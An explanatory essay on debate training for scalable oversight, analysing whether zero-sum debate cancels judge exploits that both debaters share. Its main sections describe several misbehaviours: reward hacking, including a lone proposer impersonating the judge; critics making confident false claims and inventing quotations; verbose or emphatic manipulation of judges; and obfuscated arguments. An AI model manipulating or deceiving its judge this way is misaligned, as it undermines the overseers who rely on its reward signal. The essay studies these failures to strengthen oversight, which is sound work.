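# Whether zero-sum debate cancels judge exploits that both debaters share

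## How debate training works and what a judge exploit is

Debate training trains an AI system on questions whose answers the supervisor cannot check alone. Two AI debaters, usually copies of one model, argue in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The judge picks a winner, and the training algorithm uses that verdict as the reward, adjusting the model to make winning arguments more likely. Researchers consider debate training a form of scalable oversight, which aims to keep supervision useful once AI systems know more than the people supervising them.

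The judge is the weak point in debate training. A debater is rewarded for winning, so it benefits from anything that sways the verdict, whether or not it has to do with the truth. A common reply is that the opponent can use the same tricks, so they should cancel out, but whether they do depends on the details of the game.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two debaters see a question and each give an answer, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, then a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss. The debaters learn by self-play, in which copies of one model play both sides, much as Go programs had learned by playing against themselves.

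The running example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, and a judge who hears only that may well prefer Bali because it is warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument down to a claim simple enough to check, without surveying everything relevant to the choice. If Bob had a more damaging line of argument, he would have used it, so an answer that survives the one he chose has, in effect, survived the others too. This inference holds only if the opponent is strong and trying to win.

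The case for debate training rests on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, they hoped, both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could at any equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies such that neither debater gains by changing only its own). They said the claim is empirical and offered one small test of it. Their judge was an image classifier that guessed handwritten digits from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When two debaters, one honest and one lying, each declared a digit and took turns revealing pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. This is encouraging, but debaters who argue in sentences can present false evidence, which the debaters in this test could not do with pixels.

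Results with language are more mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges went from 41.3% correct before reading a debate to 57.6% after. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from about 85% to 79%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Nobody had trained these debaters to beat these judges, so the results don't show how debate training would affect the judges' accuracy.

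### Assigned answers, or a proposer and a critic

Most experiments since 2018 use one of two formats. In one, the experimenter assigns the debaters opposing answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used multiple-choice questions about short stories, giving one debater the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Each debater gave two speeches, and in each round both wrote at the same time without seeing what the other was writing. Each debater's reward was the judge's final confidence in its side.

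This format makes measurement easy because exactly one side is right. But one debater must always defend the wrong answer, whereas Irving and colleagues counted it as a strength of their design that "no one is forced to lie." Training also cannot improve the answers themselves.

In the other format, a proposer gives an answer and a critic argues against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used this format at Google DeepMind for competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward). One model played both roles under different prompts, and a smaller model, which was never updated during training, judged whether the proposer's final answer was correct. In a longer version, the proposer also gave a rebuttal.

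The proposer chooses its answer, but the critic always has to argue against it, because the critic gains only when the judge rejects the proposal. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this in a blog post that shares the paper's title. After training, they keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so in their view the critic may even lie, as long as its pressure leads the proposer to give correct answers.

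### One debate, from answer to reward

This invented example is far easier than the problems in that study. A proposer must count the positive whole numbers below 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. It counts 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5, and answers 52. The critic objects that 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 appear in both counts, so the total should be 46. A weak judge might have missed the double counting on its own, but it can check whether those six numbers are divisible by both 3 and 5.

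Kenton and colleagues sample the judge eight times and average the votes. Suppose two of the eight accept the proposal. The proposer's reward r is then 2/8, or 0.25, and the critic's is 1 − r, or 0.75. The training algorithm makes solutions like this one less likely when the model plays proposer, and objections like that one more likely when it plays critic. (Kenton and colleagues also subtract penalties for bad formatting and for overlong critiques, which complicates the sums a little.)

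The two rewards add up to one, so strictly speaking the game is constant-sum. Subtracting ½ from each reward gives r − ½ and ½ − r, which add up to zero. Because this subtracts the same constant from every outcome, each debater still ranks its options the same way, and the equilibria are unchanged.

Now suppose the proposer gives the correct answer, 46. The critic has no valid objection, but its reward is still 1 − r, so it claims that the solution missed the twentieth multiple of 5, which is 100. This objection is wrong because the question covers only numbers below 100. If three of eight votes still go against the proposer, the critic earns 0.375, whereas an honest concession might have earned it nothing.

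### Judge exploits, and who can use them

The critic's last move is a judge exploit, which is anything a debater can do that raises its chance of winning without making its case more correct. A confident false claim is one kind. Length is another, because many judges, both human and AI, mistake longer arguments for better ones. A third is emphatic tone, such as bold type, capitals and announcements that the other side has made a catastrophic error. Kenton and colleagues saw critics use each of these in at least one run, and the false claims included invented quotations.

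Human judges can be exploited too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 participants debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten the speeches of either the true or the false side to exploit a known bias, by adding length, jargon or fallacies, or by arranging the argument so that early information would stick. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, though none was statistically significant on its own.

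Liu and colleagues measured the 8.6 points using only rewrites that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, which selects for tricks that work. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never copied the trick or called it out. The figure therefore doesn't measure what a debater gains from a trick in a real contest. Calling out the trick might have helped the opponent, since participants who correctly spotted which side was using a device chose that side 48% of the time, against 63% for everyone else.

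Who can use an exploit matters most for whether its effects cancel. A shared exploit is one that both debaters can use with equal effect. For example, if the judge likes long speeches and both debaters can write as much as they want, length is a shared exploit. These are the exploits whose effects people expect to cancel.

Other exploits work better for whoever defends the false answer. Irving and colleagues worried about a judge who already believes a falsehood, since the debater defending it starts ahead and the honest opponent has no matching prejudice to appeal to. The rules of their digit experiment created a similar advantage. The classifier was easy to persuade that a 5 was an 8, and debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest debater could not point to the blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

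Still other exploits depend on speaking order. A debater who speaks last can make a claim that the opponent has no chance to answer, and one who speaks first can frame the dispute. The better position seems to vary with the setting. Liu and colleagues found their participants 63% accurate when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Carro and colleagues, by contrast, had their debaters write simultaneously because earlier work had found that judges tended to favor the second speaker.

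Which of these classes an exploit belongs to depends on how the debate is set up. Length, for example, stops being a shared exploit when one debater is allowed more words than the other. In the proposer–critic format the classes overlap, because the critic always speaks after the proposal and also argues the false side whenever the proposal is correct.

### Training with no opponent

The natural comparison for debate is the single-player baseline, in which the answering model trains directly on the judge's verdict and nobody argues back. Irving and colleagues' notation makes the difference clear. Write H(q, x) = 1 when the judge accepts answer x to question q. A model training alone is looking for some x such that H(q, x) = 1. If the judge makes mistakes, some wrong answers satisfy this as well as right ones do, and on hard questions a convincing wrong answer may be much easier to find. Add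 a critic who replies with y, and the proposer needs an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y. A wrong answer then gets through only if no available reply exposes it. (The condition cuts the other way as well, since a single misleading y that turns the judge against a correct x is enough to sink it.)

Reward hacking occurs when reward rises during training while the quality that the developers wanted it to measure stalls or falls. In the single-player baseline that Kenton and colleagues ran, reward kept climbing after the accuracy of the answers had peaked and begun to fall, and the model began inserting commentary in the voice of the judge or of a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions did this. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesise that strong optimisation will eventually exploit any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training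 prevents it. Every single-player setup they tried supported this hypothesis.

Judges can be too easily persuaded even before any model is trained against them. Arnesen and colleagues report that an untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with a lone advocate 72% of the time, though the advocate was defending the right answer only half the time. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) sorted judges' mistakes in 20 settings, some with debate and some without. In 14 of them, at least 70% of the mistakes were cases where the judge accepted a wrong answer. A proposer with no opponent is rewarded whenever the judge makes this kind of mistake.

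Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used best-of-N, a substitute for training that takes less compute. It samples N outputs and keeps the one the judge scores highest. As they raised N for lone advocates, persuasiveness increased more for those defending wrong answers than for those defending right ones, and judge accuracy fell. When they optimised debaters to win against an opponent, judge accuracy rose.

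*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats debate as an online learning problem and shows that a judge who gets only a few debates wrong can greatly increase the learner's error.

### Win rate, judge accuracy and proposal accuracy

A debater's win rate is the share of its debates in which the judge sides with it. When a model debates a copy of itself with assigned answers, its overall win rate is 50% no matter how good it gets. Arnesen and colleagues so had each version of their model debate all the others, twice per question with the sides swapped. Ignoring any penalties, the proposer's win rate in the proposer–critic format is the average of r.

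Judge accuracy is how often the verdict matches the truth. Proposal accuracy is how often the proposer's answer is correct, whatever the judge says about it, and it has no use where the experimenter hands out the answers. Some studies replace judge accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), because plain accuracy can flatter a judge. If the proposer is right 90% of the time, a judge who accepts everything is 90% accurate and has told us nothing. Its MCC is 0, and a perfect judge's is 1. With a right answers accepted, b right answers rejected, c wrong answers accepted and d wrong answers rejected,

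MCC = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)].

The measures can come apart badly. The following numbers are made up, and each row covers 100 questions.

| | Right answers: accepted / rejected | Wrong answers: accepted / rejected | Proposer's win rate | Judge accuracy | MCC | Proposal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 / 10 | 10 / 30 | 60% | 80% | 0.58 | 60% |
| After training alone | 54 / 1 | 40 / 5 | 94% | 59% | 0.19 | 55% |
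| After training with a critic | 40 / 35 | 3 / 22 | 43% | 62% | 0.36 | 75% |

Training the proposer alone leads to clear reward hacking, because the proposer wins nearly every time but is right less often than when it started. The bottom row is harder to classify. The critic has learned to persuade the judge to reject correct answers, so the judge is much less reliable and the proposer wins less, but the proposer solves 15 more problems in every hundred. Kenton and colleagues measure reward hacking by whether the judge's MCC falls during training, and by that test the bottom row counts as hacking. A developer who uses only the proposer's first answer might still be happy with the result.

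## Why an exploit open to both sides should cancel

A model trained against a fixed judge keeps improving while the judge stays the same. In debate, the model's opponent improves too. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on competition mathematics in *Research update: RL on debate games*, partly because they hoped a strong adversary in a zero-sum game would give some defence against exploitation of the grader. When both debaters can use the same exploit, the hope is that whatever one gains from it, the other takes back by using it as well.

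### A model in which exploits add up

Let d be the true side's advantage in evidence, e_T the strength of the exploit that the true side uses, and e_F the strength of the one that the false side uses. Suppose that

P(true side wins) = σ(d + e_T − e_F), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% at zero and approaches 100% as the number grows. The quantities in the bracket are log-odds, so adding 1 multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.7.

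This is a common way to model contests. Arnesen and colleagues used the same rule, called the Bradley–Terry model, to turn the judge's scores for two speeches into the probability of preferring one of them. There is also a reason to add up evidence in log-odds, because *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) shows that an ideal judge would do this with independent pieces of evidence. Most of the argument depends on the further assumption that exploits are added to the same sum.

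In this example, d = 1 and each debater may use a single exploit of strength 2. The table gives the true side's chance of winning.

| | False side doesn't use the exploit | False side uses it |
|---|---|---|
| True side doesn't use the exploit | 73% | 27% |
| True side uses it | 95% | 73% |

Each debater does better by using the exploit, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is therefore the bottom right cell, where the true side wins 73% of the time, the same as if neither debater used the exploit. The exploit's strength makes no difference, because the two e terms cancel whatever their size. If several exploits are available, both debaters pick the strongest one and the e terms still cancel.

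Once both debaters are using the strongest exploit, they can gain only by changing d, either by finding better evidence or by defending a better answer. Suppose the debaters choose their own answers, and that a debate between two equally good answers is a coin flip. A debater with the true answer wins 73% of the time against a false answer and 50% against another true one. A debater with a false answer wins 50% of the time against another false answer and 27% against a true one, so the true answer is the better choice whichever kind the opponent picks. The argument is attractive because training still favours true answers when the judge is very easy to exploit, as long as the exploits are even.

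### The same exploit with one answer

Without an opponent, nothing offsets the exploit. Suppose the judge accepts a right answer 73% of the time and a wrong one 27% of the time when both are presented plainly. With an exploit of strength 2, the judge accepts the wrong answer 73% of the time and the right one 95%. The advantage of being right falls from 46 percentage points to 22. An exploit of strength 4 reduces it to about 4 points.

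Right answers still earn slightly more, but the model can now gain as much by learning the exploit as by learning the mathematics. A model with a wrong answer gains 46 points from the exploit of strength 2, the same as it would have gained by solving the problem, and 68 points from the exploit of strength 4.

An experiment with best-of-N sampling fits this picture. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) raised N from 1 to 20 on programming problems. Without a critic, the proposer's win rate rose and its accuracy fell. Adding a critic round removed the effect. The experiment used ten problems, though, and a critic that points out bugs could produce the same result without any exploits cancelling.

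### Three things "cancels" can mean

The claim that a shared exploit cancels may mean that neither debater gains win rate from it, that the judge's verdicts are as accurate as before, or that the model learns nothing bad from using it. Each of these needs a different argument.

Equal exploits lead to equal win rates, but equal win rates show little because self-play with assigned answers produces them anyway. Kenton and colleagues point out that a self-play win rate can stay level while both players change their strategies. To detect such changes, they paired proposers with critics from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. The proposer seemed to keep improving until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic until about 25%. This shows that both were learning, but because the same judge decided all these debates, it cannot show whether they were learning mathematics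 or persuasion.

Accuracy stays at σ(d) only if the exploit doesn't change d. The zero-sum rule doesn't guarantee this, because it only fixes how the debaters split the reward. They can split it fairly while their matching exploits hide the evidence the judge needs.

The model leaves out what the debaters learn, but it implies that each has a strong incentive to use an exploit even when both using it leaves the outcome unchanged. If only the true side gave it up, that side's win rate would fall from 73% to 27%. Training therefore keeps rewarding the exploit on both sides and, when the cancellation is perfect, produces a debater that manipulates the judge at full strength whichever side it argues.

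How much this matters depends partly on how the developers use the model. If they use only the proposer's first answer, users never see the critic's tricks, but the model they get has still learned them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that a coding agent which often earns reward by getting around its user's intent could come to act more generally as though the ends justify the means. They see debate as a way to stop supervision mistakes from having this effect. But a shared exploit that both debaters keep using also earns reward, and even if it cancels, that gives no reason to expect the habit to stay inside the debate.

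### What has to hold

For the judge to remain as accurate as it was without the exploit, the additive model needs five conditions:

1. Both debaters have the same exploits available.
2. An exploit moves the judge by the same amount whichever answer it supports and whichever turn it comes in.
3. The exploit doesn't change how much weight the judge gives to evidence.
4. Using the exploit takes no space or attention away from evidence.
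5. Both debaters find the exploit, at about the same time.

Self-play helps with the first and last of these but guarantees neither. Copies of one model have the same abilities, but a debater defending a false answer can have uses for a fabricated fact that its opponent does not. The copies also play under different prompts, so the model may learn a trick as critic and not use it as proposer. While only one debater uses the exploit, the debate falls in one of the lopsided cells of the table. If the false side finds the exploit first, it wins 73% of the time, and training rewards wrong answers for as long as that lasts.

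An exploit open to both debaters cancels only if it works equally well for each. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues put no word limit on the critic. Its critiques grew much longer, and it was soon winning on almost all prompts because the judge favoured verbose arguments. The proposer could also write at length, since even the word limits in later runs covered only critiques and rebuttals, not its solution, but it evidently benefited less from doing so.

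When turns are short, an exploit takes up space the debater could use for argument. A critic with 100 words who uses 40 of them to declare a catastrophic error has 60 left to explain the error itself. A dishonest debater can also make the honest one use up turns. Kovařík and Carey construct a case in which the dishonest debater points to a fact that would rule out the true answer unless a second, equally unlikely fact offsets it. The judge's belief in the true answer drops to zero until the honest debater uses a turn to reveal the second fact. In a harsher version, the honest debater needs several turns to undo the effect of one. The judge in this construction reasons perfectly but has limited patience, and when that runs out, it goes with its first impression.

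### Swapping sides and turns

Irving and colleagues suggested three ways to counter an advantage from speaking order. The debaters can speak simultaneously. They can debate the question twice, each going first once, with the judge deciding who did better overall. Or the judge can give the disadvantaged speaker a fixed bonus, like the extra points (*komi*) that the second player receives in Go. Arnesen and colleagues had debaters write simultaneously and showed the judge their speeches in random order. In their tournament, debaters also swapped answers and debated again, because some answers are easier to defend. A debater won if the judge's average confidence in that debater over the two debates was above 50%.

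These measures make the contest fair to the debaters, but they don't necessarily make the judge accurate. Suppose the last speaker gets a bonus of 2 in log-odds, and again d = 1. The true side wins 95% of the time when it speaks last and 27% when it speaks first. If a coin flip decides the order, neither debater has an advantage on average, but the true side wins only 61% of debates instead of 73%. Holding the debate in both orders and averaging the judge's log-odds can recover the loss, because 3 and −1 average to 1, and σ(1) is 73%. An equal bonus for the first speaker would work as well if the designers knew how large to make it.

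Swapping sides doesn't remove an exploit that favors whoever defends the false answer. If that debater gets the bonus of 2, each debater wins 27% of debates when defending the true answer and 73% when defending the false one. Their overall records are identical, so a tournament table would look fair even though the judge is wrong 73% of the time.

The proposer–critic format leaves less to swap, since nobody can criticise an answer before hearing it. Wells and colleagues suggest simultaneous final statements, which would stop the critic from having the last word, but the critic would still have seen the proposal before choosing how to attack it.

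### Exposing an exploit instead of matching it

The opponent could also tell the judge about an exploit instead of using it too. Irving and colleagues relied on this for the most alarming exploits, in which an AI system tries to talk a person into doing something dangerous. They thought one short sentence was unlikely to succeed, so if the rules keep statements short, the other debater has time to point out the attempt and win. They also proposed telling judges to punish misleading behaviour once the opponent has revealed it, even if the debate then fails to settle the original question.

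A small addition to the model shows when this pays. Suppose the false side uses an exploit of strength e. The true side can match it, which brings the log-odds back to d. Or it can expose it. Say that exposure removes a share k of the exploit's effect, and that the judge also imposes a penalty p on the user. The log-odds are then

d − (1 − k)e + p,

and exposing beats matching when p is greater than (1 − k)e. With d = 1 and e = 2, a judge who disregards the exploit completely but imposes no penalty gives the true side 73%, the same as matching would. A penalty of 1 raises that to 88%. If the judge disregards only half of the exploit and imposes no penalty, the true side gets 50% and should have matched. (A debater with enough room can do both, provided that the judge doesn't mind the hypocrisy.)

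If the penalty for an exposed exploit outweighs its benefit, using the exploit lowers a debater's win rate, and training should push both debaters away from it. Matching the opponent's exploit cannot create this pressure. The experiments of Kenton and colleagues show some sign of the effect. A proposer trained alone learned to impersonate the judge. Late in training with a critic, the proposer did not show the same hacking behaviours, although it still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. By then, one of the critic's two main strategies was to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which the judge found convincing. The other was to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Kenton and colleagues say they do not fully understand which hacking behaviours debate prevents, so exposure is only one possible explanation.

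Exposing an exploit also helps only if the judge can use that information. In the code and logic tasks of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate improved the judge's verdicts only when the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was alone. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening stance, and the rebuttals made no difference. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe some judges who failed to benefit because they summarised the critic's reasoning instead of engaging with it. Such a judge treats an accusation as just another assertion, so k is close to zero.

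Arnesen and colleagues came close to separating the effects of matching an opponent's exploit and refuting it by comparing debate with two baselines. In the first, the judge heard a lone advocate for each answer in separate sessions, and the researchers averaged the results. Averaging cancels a bias that makes the judge score everybody too high or too low. In the second, the judge read both advocates together, but neither advocate had seen what the other wrote. They could reply to each other only in debate. Reading the two advocates together closed most of the accuracy gap between a lone advocate and a debate, so replies added fairly little at that point. Over debate training, however, judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, whereas accuracy with the paired advocates showed no upward trend as they became more persuasive. The replies may explain this difference, but so may the training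 itself, because the advocates had trained alone and the debaters had trained against an opponent.

A more basic objection to relying on exposure is that catching one debater in a lie does not show that the other is right. People often defend true conclusions with bad arguments. If the judge votes for whichever answer now seems more likely to be true, exposing a lie removes little more than the support that lie provided. The penalty p is then close to zero, and exposing an exploit is at best as good as matching it. If the judge punishes every caught lie regardless, the incentive is stronger, but some right answers will lose. For example, if a true side with d = 1 adds one false embellishment and is caught, a penalty of 2 leaves it with a 27% chance of winning.

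The size of the penalty is hard to get right at any stage of training. Early on, both debaters argue badly, and a lie from one of them is weak evidence of whose answer is correct. Later, if the proposer has become mostly honest, most accusations against it will be false, and the judge has good reason to ignore them. Wells and colleagues suggest a large penalty for the critic whenever the proposer can identify a critique as spurious. This would discourage false accusations, but the judge would then have to decide whether the proposer's complaint about the critique was itself genuine.

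Some dishonest arguments also take too much work to expose. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the obfuscated arguments problem, in which one debater can efficiently produce a dishonest argument that its opponent cannot efficiently refute. The opponent might know that something is wrong but be unable to say where. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* raises the related doubt that honest and dishonest arguments may be equally open to attack, in which case the game may have many equilibria and it becomes hard to train debaters to reach the honest one.

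### Kovařík and Carey's debate game

The additive model takes d as given. Kovařík and Carey start a step earlier and ask how much of the evidence reaches the judge when both debaters play as well as they can. In their debate game, both debaters know the true state of the world and the judge does not. The debaters answer the question simultaneously and then take turns making arguments. The judge can then run one experiment, such as checking a single fact, before awarding a score u to one debater and −u to the other. The higher scorer's answer becomes the outcome. Kovařík and Carey call a debate ε-truth promoting if, at every equilibrium, the outcome is within ε of the truth.

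Most of their results concern a toy version called feature debate. The world is a list of features, and each debater reveals one feature per turn for N turns. The debaters don't lie, on the assumption that the opponent would point out a lie and the judge would check it. The judge updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, taking each revealed feature at face value. If the answer depends on no more than N features, the judge reaches the right answer, because an honest debater can reveal them all without help. With N + 1 relevant features, the judge's error can be as large as the scale allows. Suppose the question is whether all N + 1 features equal 1, and they do. The honest debater runs out of turns one feature short, and the dishonest one only has to reveal irrelevant features. So even a judge with no exploitable flaws can favour the false side. In the additive model, d is then negative, and cancelling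 the exploits perfectly would preserve the wrong verdict.

The case with independent evidence works out more neatly. Each revealed feature shifts the judge's log-odds by a fixed amount, and each debater's best strategy is to play its N strongest pieces. The judge ends at

p₀ + (the N strongest pieces for) − (the N strongest pieces against),

where p₀ is the judge's starting log-odds. Speaking order makes no difference here. The judge's remaining error is the difference between the evidence that each side had no time to present, so the judge is exactly right only when the unspoken evidence cancels as well.

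In feature debates where the pieces of evidence interact, speaking order can matter a great deal. Kovařík and Carey's test compares the judge's final belief when the debater pushing for a high value speaks last with its final belief when that debater speaks first. The debate's worst-case error is at least half the gap between the two, so if reversing the order changes the result a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. A small gap is less informative, since a judge strongly prejudiced toward one answer may reach the same wrong verdict in either order.

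Kovařík and Carey's results don't cover prejudice of that kind, because their proofs assume an ideal judge who starts from the true distribution of worlds and updates correctly. They leave departures from this to future work, but suggest modelling a biased judge as one who starts from the wrong distribution. With independent evidence, an error in the prior alone is a mistake in p₀, which adds a constant in favour of one *answer*, much like the prejudice that worried Irving and colleagues. Kovařík and Carey also mention debaters who find a bug in the software, or something like a bug in the human judge, and debaters who offer bribes or make threats, which work as long as the judge believes them. They add that debaters may start to collude if the rewards stop being zero-sum. Feature debate has no moves that exploit the judge, so nothing in it corresponds to e_T and e_F. Their theorems therefore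 support adding up evidence, but not the idea that exploits add up in the same way.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though no one knows which ones, and doesn't rely on those errors cancelling. Instead, it lets the critic change the judge's answers on any set of questions up to that fraction. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win only with an argument that would survive any such set of errors. But it is hard to specify which questions the fraction refers to. Trained debaters may steer the judge toward strange questions that people almost never meet, and a judge who is reliable on ordinary questions could be wrong about most of those.

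## How a cancelled exploit can still cost the judge information

A shared exploit can give neither debater an advantage and still make the judge's verdicts worse, because neither debater is rewarded for keeping the judge well informed.

### A game in which both sides give up evidence

In this invented game, one debater defends the true answer and the other a false one. Each has room for either evidence or a trick, such as emphatically claiming to have already won, but not both. The table gives the true side's chance of winning, which is also the judge's accuracy.

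| | False side uses evidence | False side uses the trick |
|---|---|---|
| True side uses evidence | 80% | 40% |
| True side uses the trick | 90% | 55% |

Switching from evidence to the trick raises the true side's chance of winning by 10 percentage points if its opponent is using evidence and by 15 if its opponent is using the trick. The false side wins whenever the true side loses, so switching raises its chance from 20% to 60% if the true side is using evidence and from 10% to 45% if the true side is using the trick. Each debater therefore does better with the trick whatever the other does, and when both use it, judge accuracy falls from 80% to 55%.

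The false side now wins 45% of the time instead of 20%. But each copy defends both sides equally often, so its overall win rate stays at 50% and does not show that the judge has become much less reliable. Training won't undo the change, because a debater that went back to evidence while its opponent kept using the trick would win 40% of debates on the true side and 10% on the false side, or 25% overall.

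The judge can lose information even when the trick is equally strong for both sides. Suppose that, in the log-odds of the additive model, the trick is worth 1.8 to whoever uses it. The true side's evidence is worth 1.2, the false side's is worth nothing, and the bare answers give the true side another 0.2. The four cells are then σ(1.4), σ(−0.4), σ(2.0) and σ(0.2), or 80%, 40%, 88% and 55%, all within two points of the table. When both debaters use the trick, the two 1.8s cancel, but the judge loses the 1.2 of evidence that the true side dropped to make room for it, while the false side gave up nothing of value. Any trick worth more than 1.2 causes the same loss, however strong it is.

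The loss also weakens the pressure toward true answers when debaters choose their own answers. If two equally good answers each win half their debates, a true answer used to beat a false one 30 percentage points more often than another false answer would. It now does so only 5 points more often. With the same noise, detecting a gap one-sixth the size takes roughly 36 times as many debates, so learning should be much slower. Another bias that favors false answers by more than 5 points could reverse the pressure.

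### Other ways to lose the evidence

If the only problem is space, longer speeches solve it. With room for both evidence and the trick, the true side is back at σ(1.4), or 80%. (Designers may have other reasons to keep speeches short.)

Longer speeches help much less if the trick makes the judge attend less to substance. In the additive model, an evidence advantage of 1 gives the true side a σ(1), or 73%, chance of winning. If both debaters shout and this makes the judge give the evidence only a fifth of its usual weight, the tricks still cancel, but the true side's chance falls to σ(0.2), or 55%. Tripling the evidence advantage would raise that chance to 95% with an attentive judge, but only to 65% with the distracted one. Even a trick that distracted the judge without persuading them would raise the false side's chance from 27% to 45%, and the true side couldn't reverse this by being distracting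 too.

A shared exploit can also shrink or erase the gap between the two sides' marks by pushing them to the top of the judge's scale. Suppose the judge marks speeches out of 10 and would give the true side 7 and the false side 5. An exploit that adds 4 to each changes the marks to 10 and 9, because the true side's mark can't go above 10. An exploit that adds 5 puts both at 10, and the judge has to guess, even if it read all the evidence carefully.

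Finally, the judge may stop checking for itself. Many judges can learn something without the debaters' help, for instance by tracing a program on a test input. Suppose the judge's own check adds 1 to the true side's log-odds, and ignore the small contribution of the bare answers. When the true side presents its evidence, checking raises the judge's accuracy from 77% to 90%. When both debaters use the trick, checking raises it from 50% to 73%, a larger gain because the debaters give the judge less information.

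One way to look for these losses is to give the same judge only the answers and see whether it does better than it does after the debate.

### Judges who stop checking once a critic speaks

The best evidence on displaced checking comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal paired stronger debaters with weaker judges from the same model family. They used 976 competitive programming problems, graded by hidden tests, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 logic puzzles, graded by exact match to a target grid. A proposer wrote a solution, and a critic read it and agreed or disagreed. The two then wrote speeches simultaneously for two rounds, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

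They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. As with the MCC, a judge who accepts everything scores low. The last two columns below give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some work of its own, such as tracing the code or deriving the puzzle's rule.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from lone advocate to debate | Judge checks for itself: lone advocate | Judge checks for itself: debate |
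|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three judges, mostly by stopping them from accepting wrong answers. In one problem, the program had to build a tree with a given total size. It accepted any total of at least n, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample inputs and declared the program correct. After the critic pointed out the bound, the judge derived it again and built a test case that neither debater had used. (The gain for this pairing shrinks to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, which the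 researchers consider the more robust estimate.)

The last two judges showed no significant gain, though the experiment could have missed an improvement of up to 3 to 5 points. They also did much less checking of their own. This drop was even clearer when the researchers removed the speeches and showed the judge only the solution, with or without the critic's opening stance. Adding that stance cut checking from 67% to 16% for gpt-oss and from 61% to 25% for the small Qwen judge. In one debate, the critic correctly warned that a program would fail when n = 0. The gpt-oss judge wrote a verification table that included a special case for n = 0, which the code did not contain, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

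Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal propose that debate helps only when the critic is a better classifier than the judge and the judge verifies what the critic says instead of summarising it. Both conditions failed in both unsuccessful pairings. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. Because the conditions failed together, the results can't show which of them matters, or whether both reflect how capable the models are. The researchers stress that with five pairings this is a hypothesis and not an established law. The checking rates are also uncertain, since a single AI model labelled the transcripts without human verification. The fall in checking from 82% to 31% is probably too large to be a labelling error, but the exact figures are less reliable.

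Accuracy held steady even though checking fell sharply, probably because these critics were about as good as the judges they replaced. A judge who deferred to the critic was relying on an opinion about as good as their own. Deferring preserves accuracy only if the critic is trying to be right. These critics were free to agree with the proposer, both debaters could win, and nobody had trained either of them to persuade the judge. When a commenter on their blog post objected that this was a scaffolded grader and not adversarial debate, Elasky and colleagues agreed that it wasn't adversarial.

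The experiment therefore shows that a critic can displace a judge's own checking. It does not demonstrate a shared exploit, because there were no matching tricks to cancel. The result matters for the two-by-two game because the judge's own checking is the main protection left when both debaters use the trick, and for some judges the mere presence of a critic removes most of that checking. If those judges faced a critic trained to win, they would have little besides the tricks to judge by.

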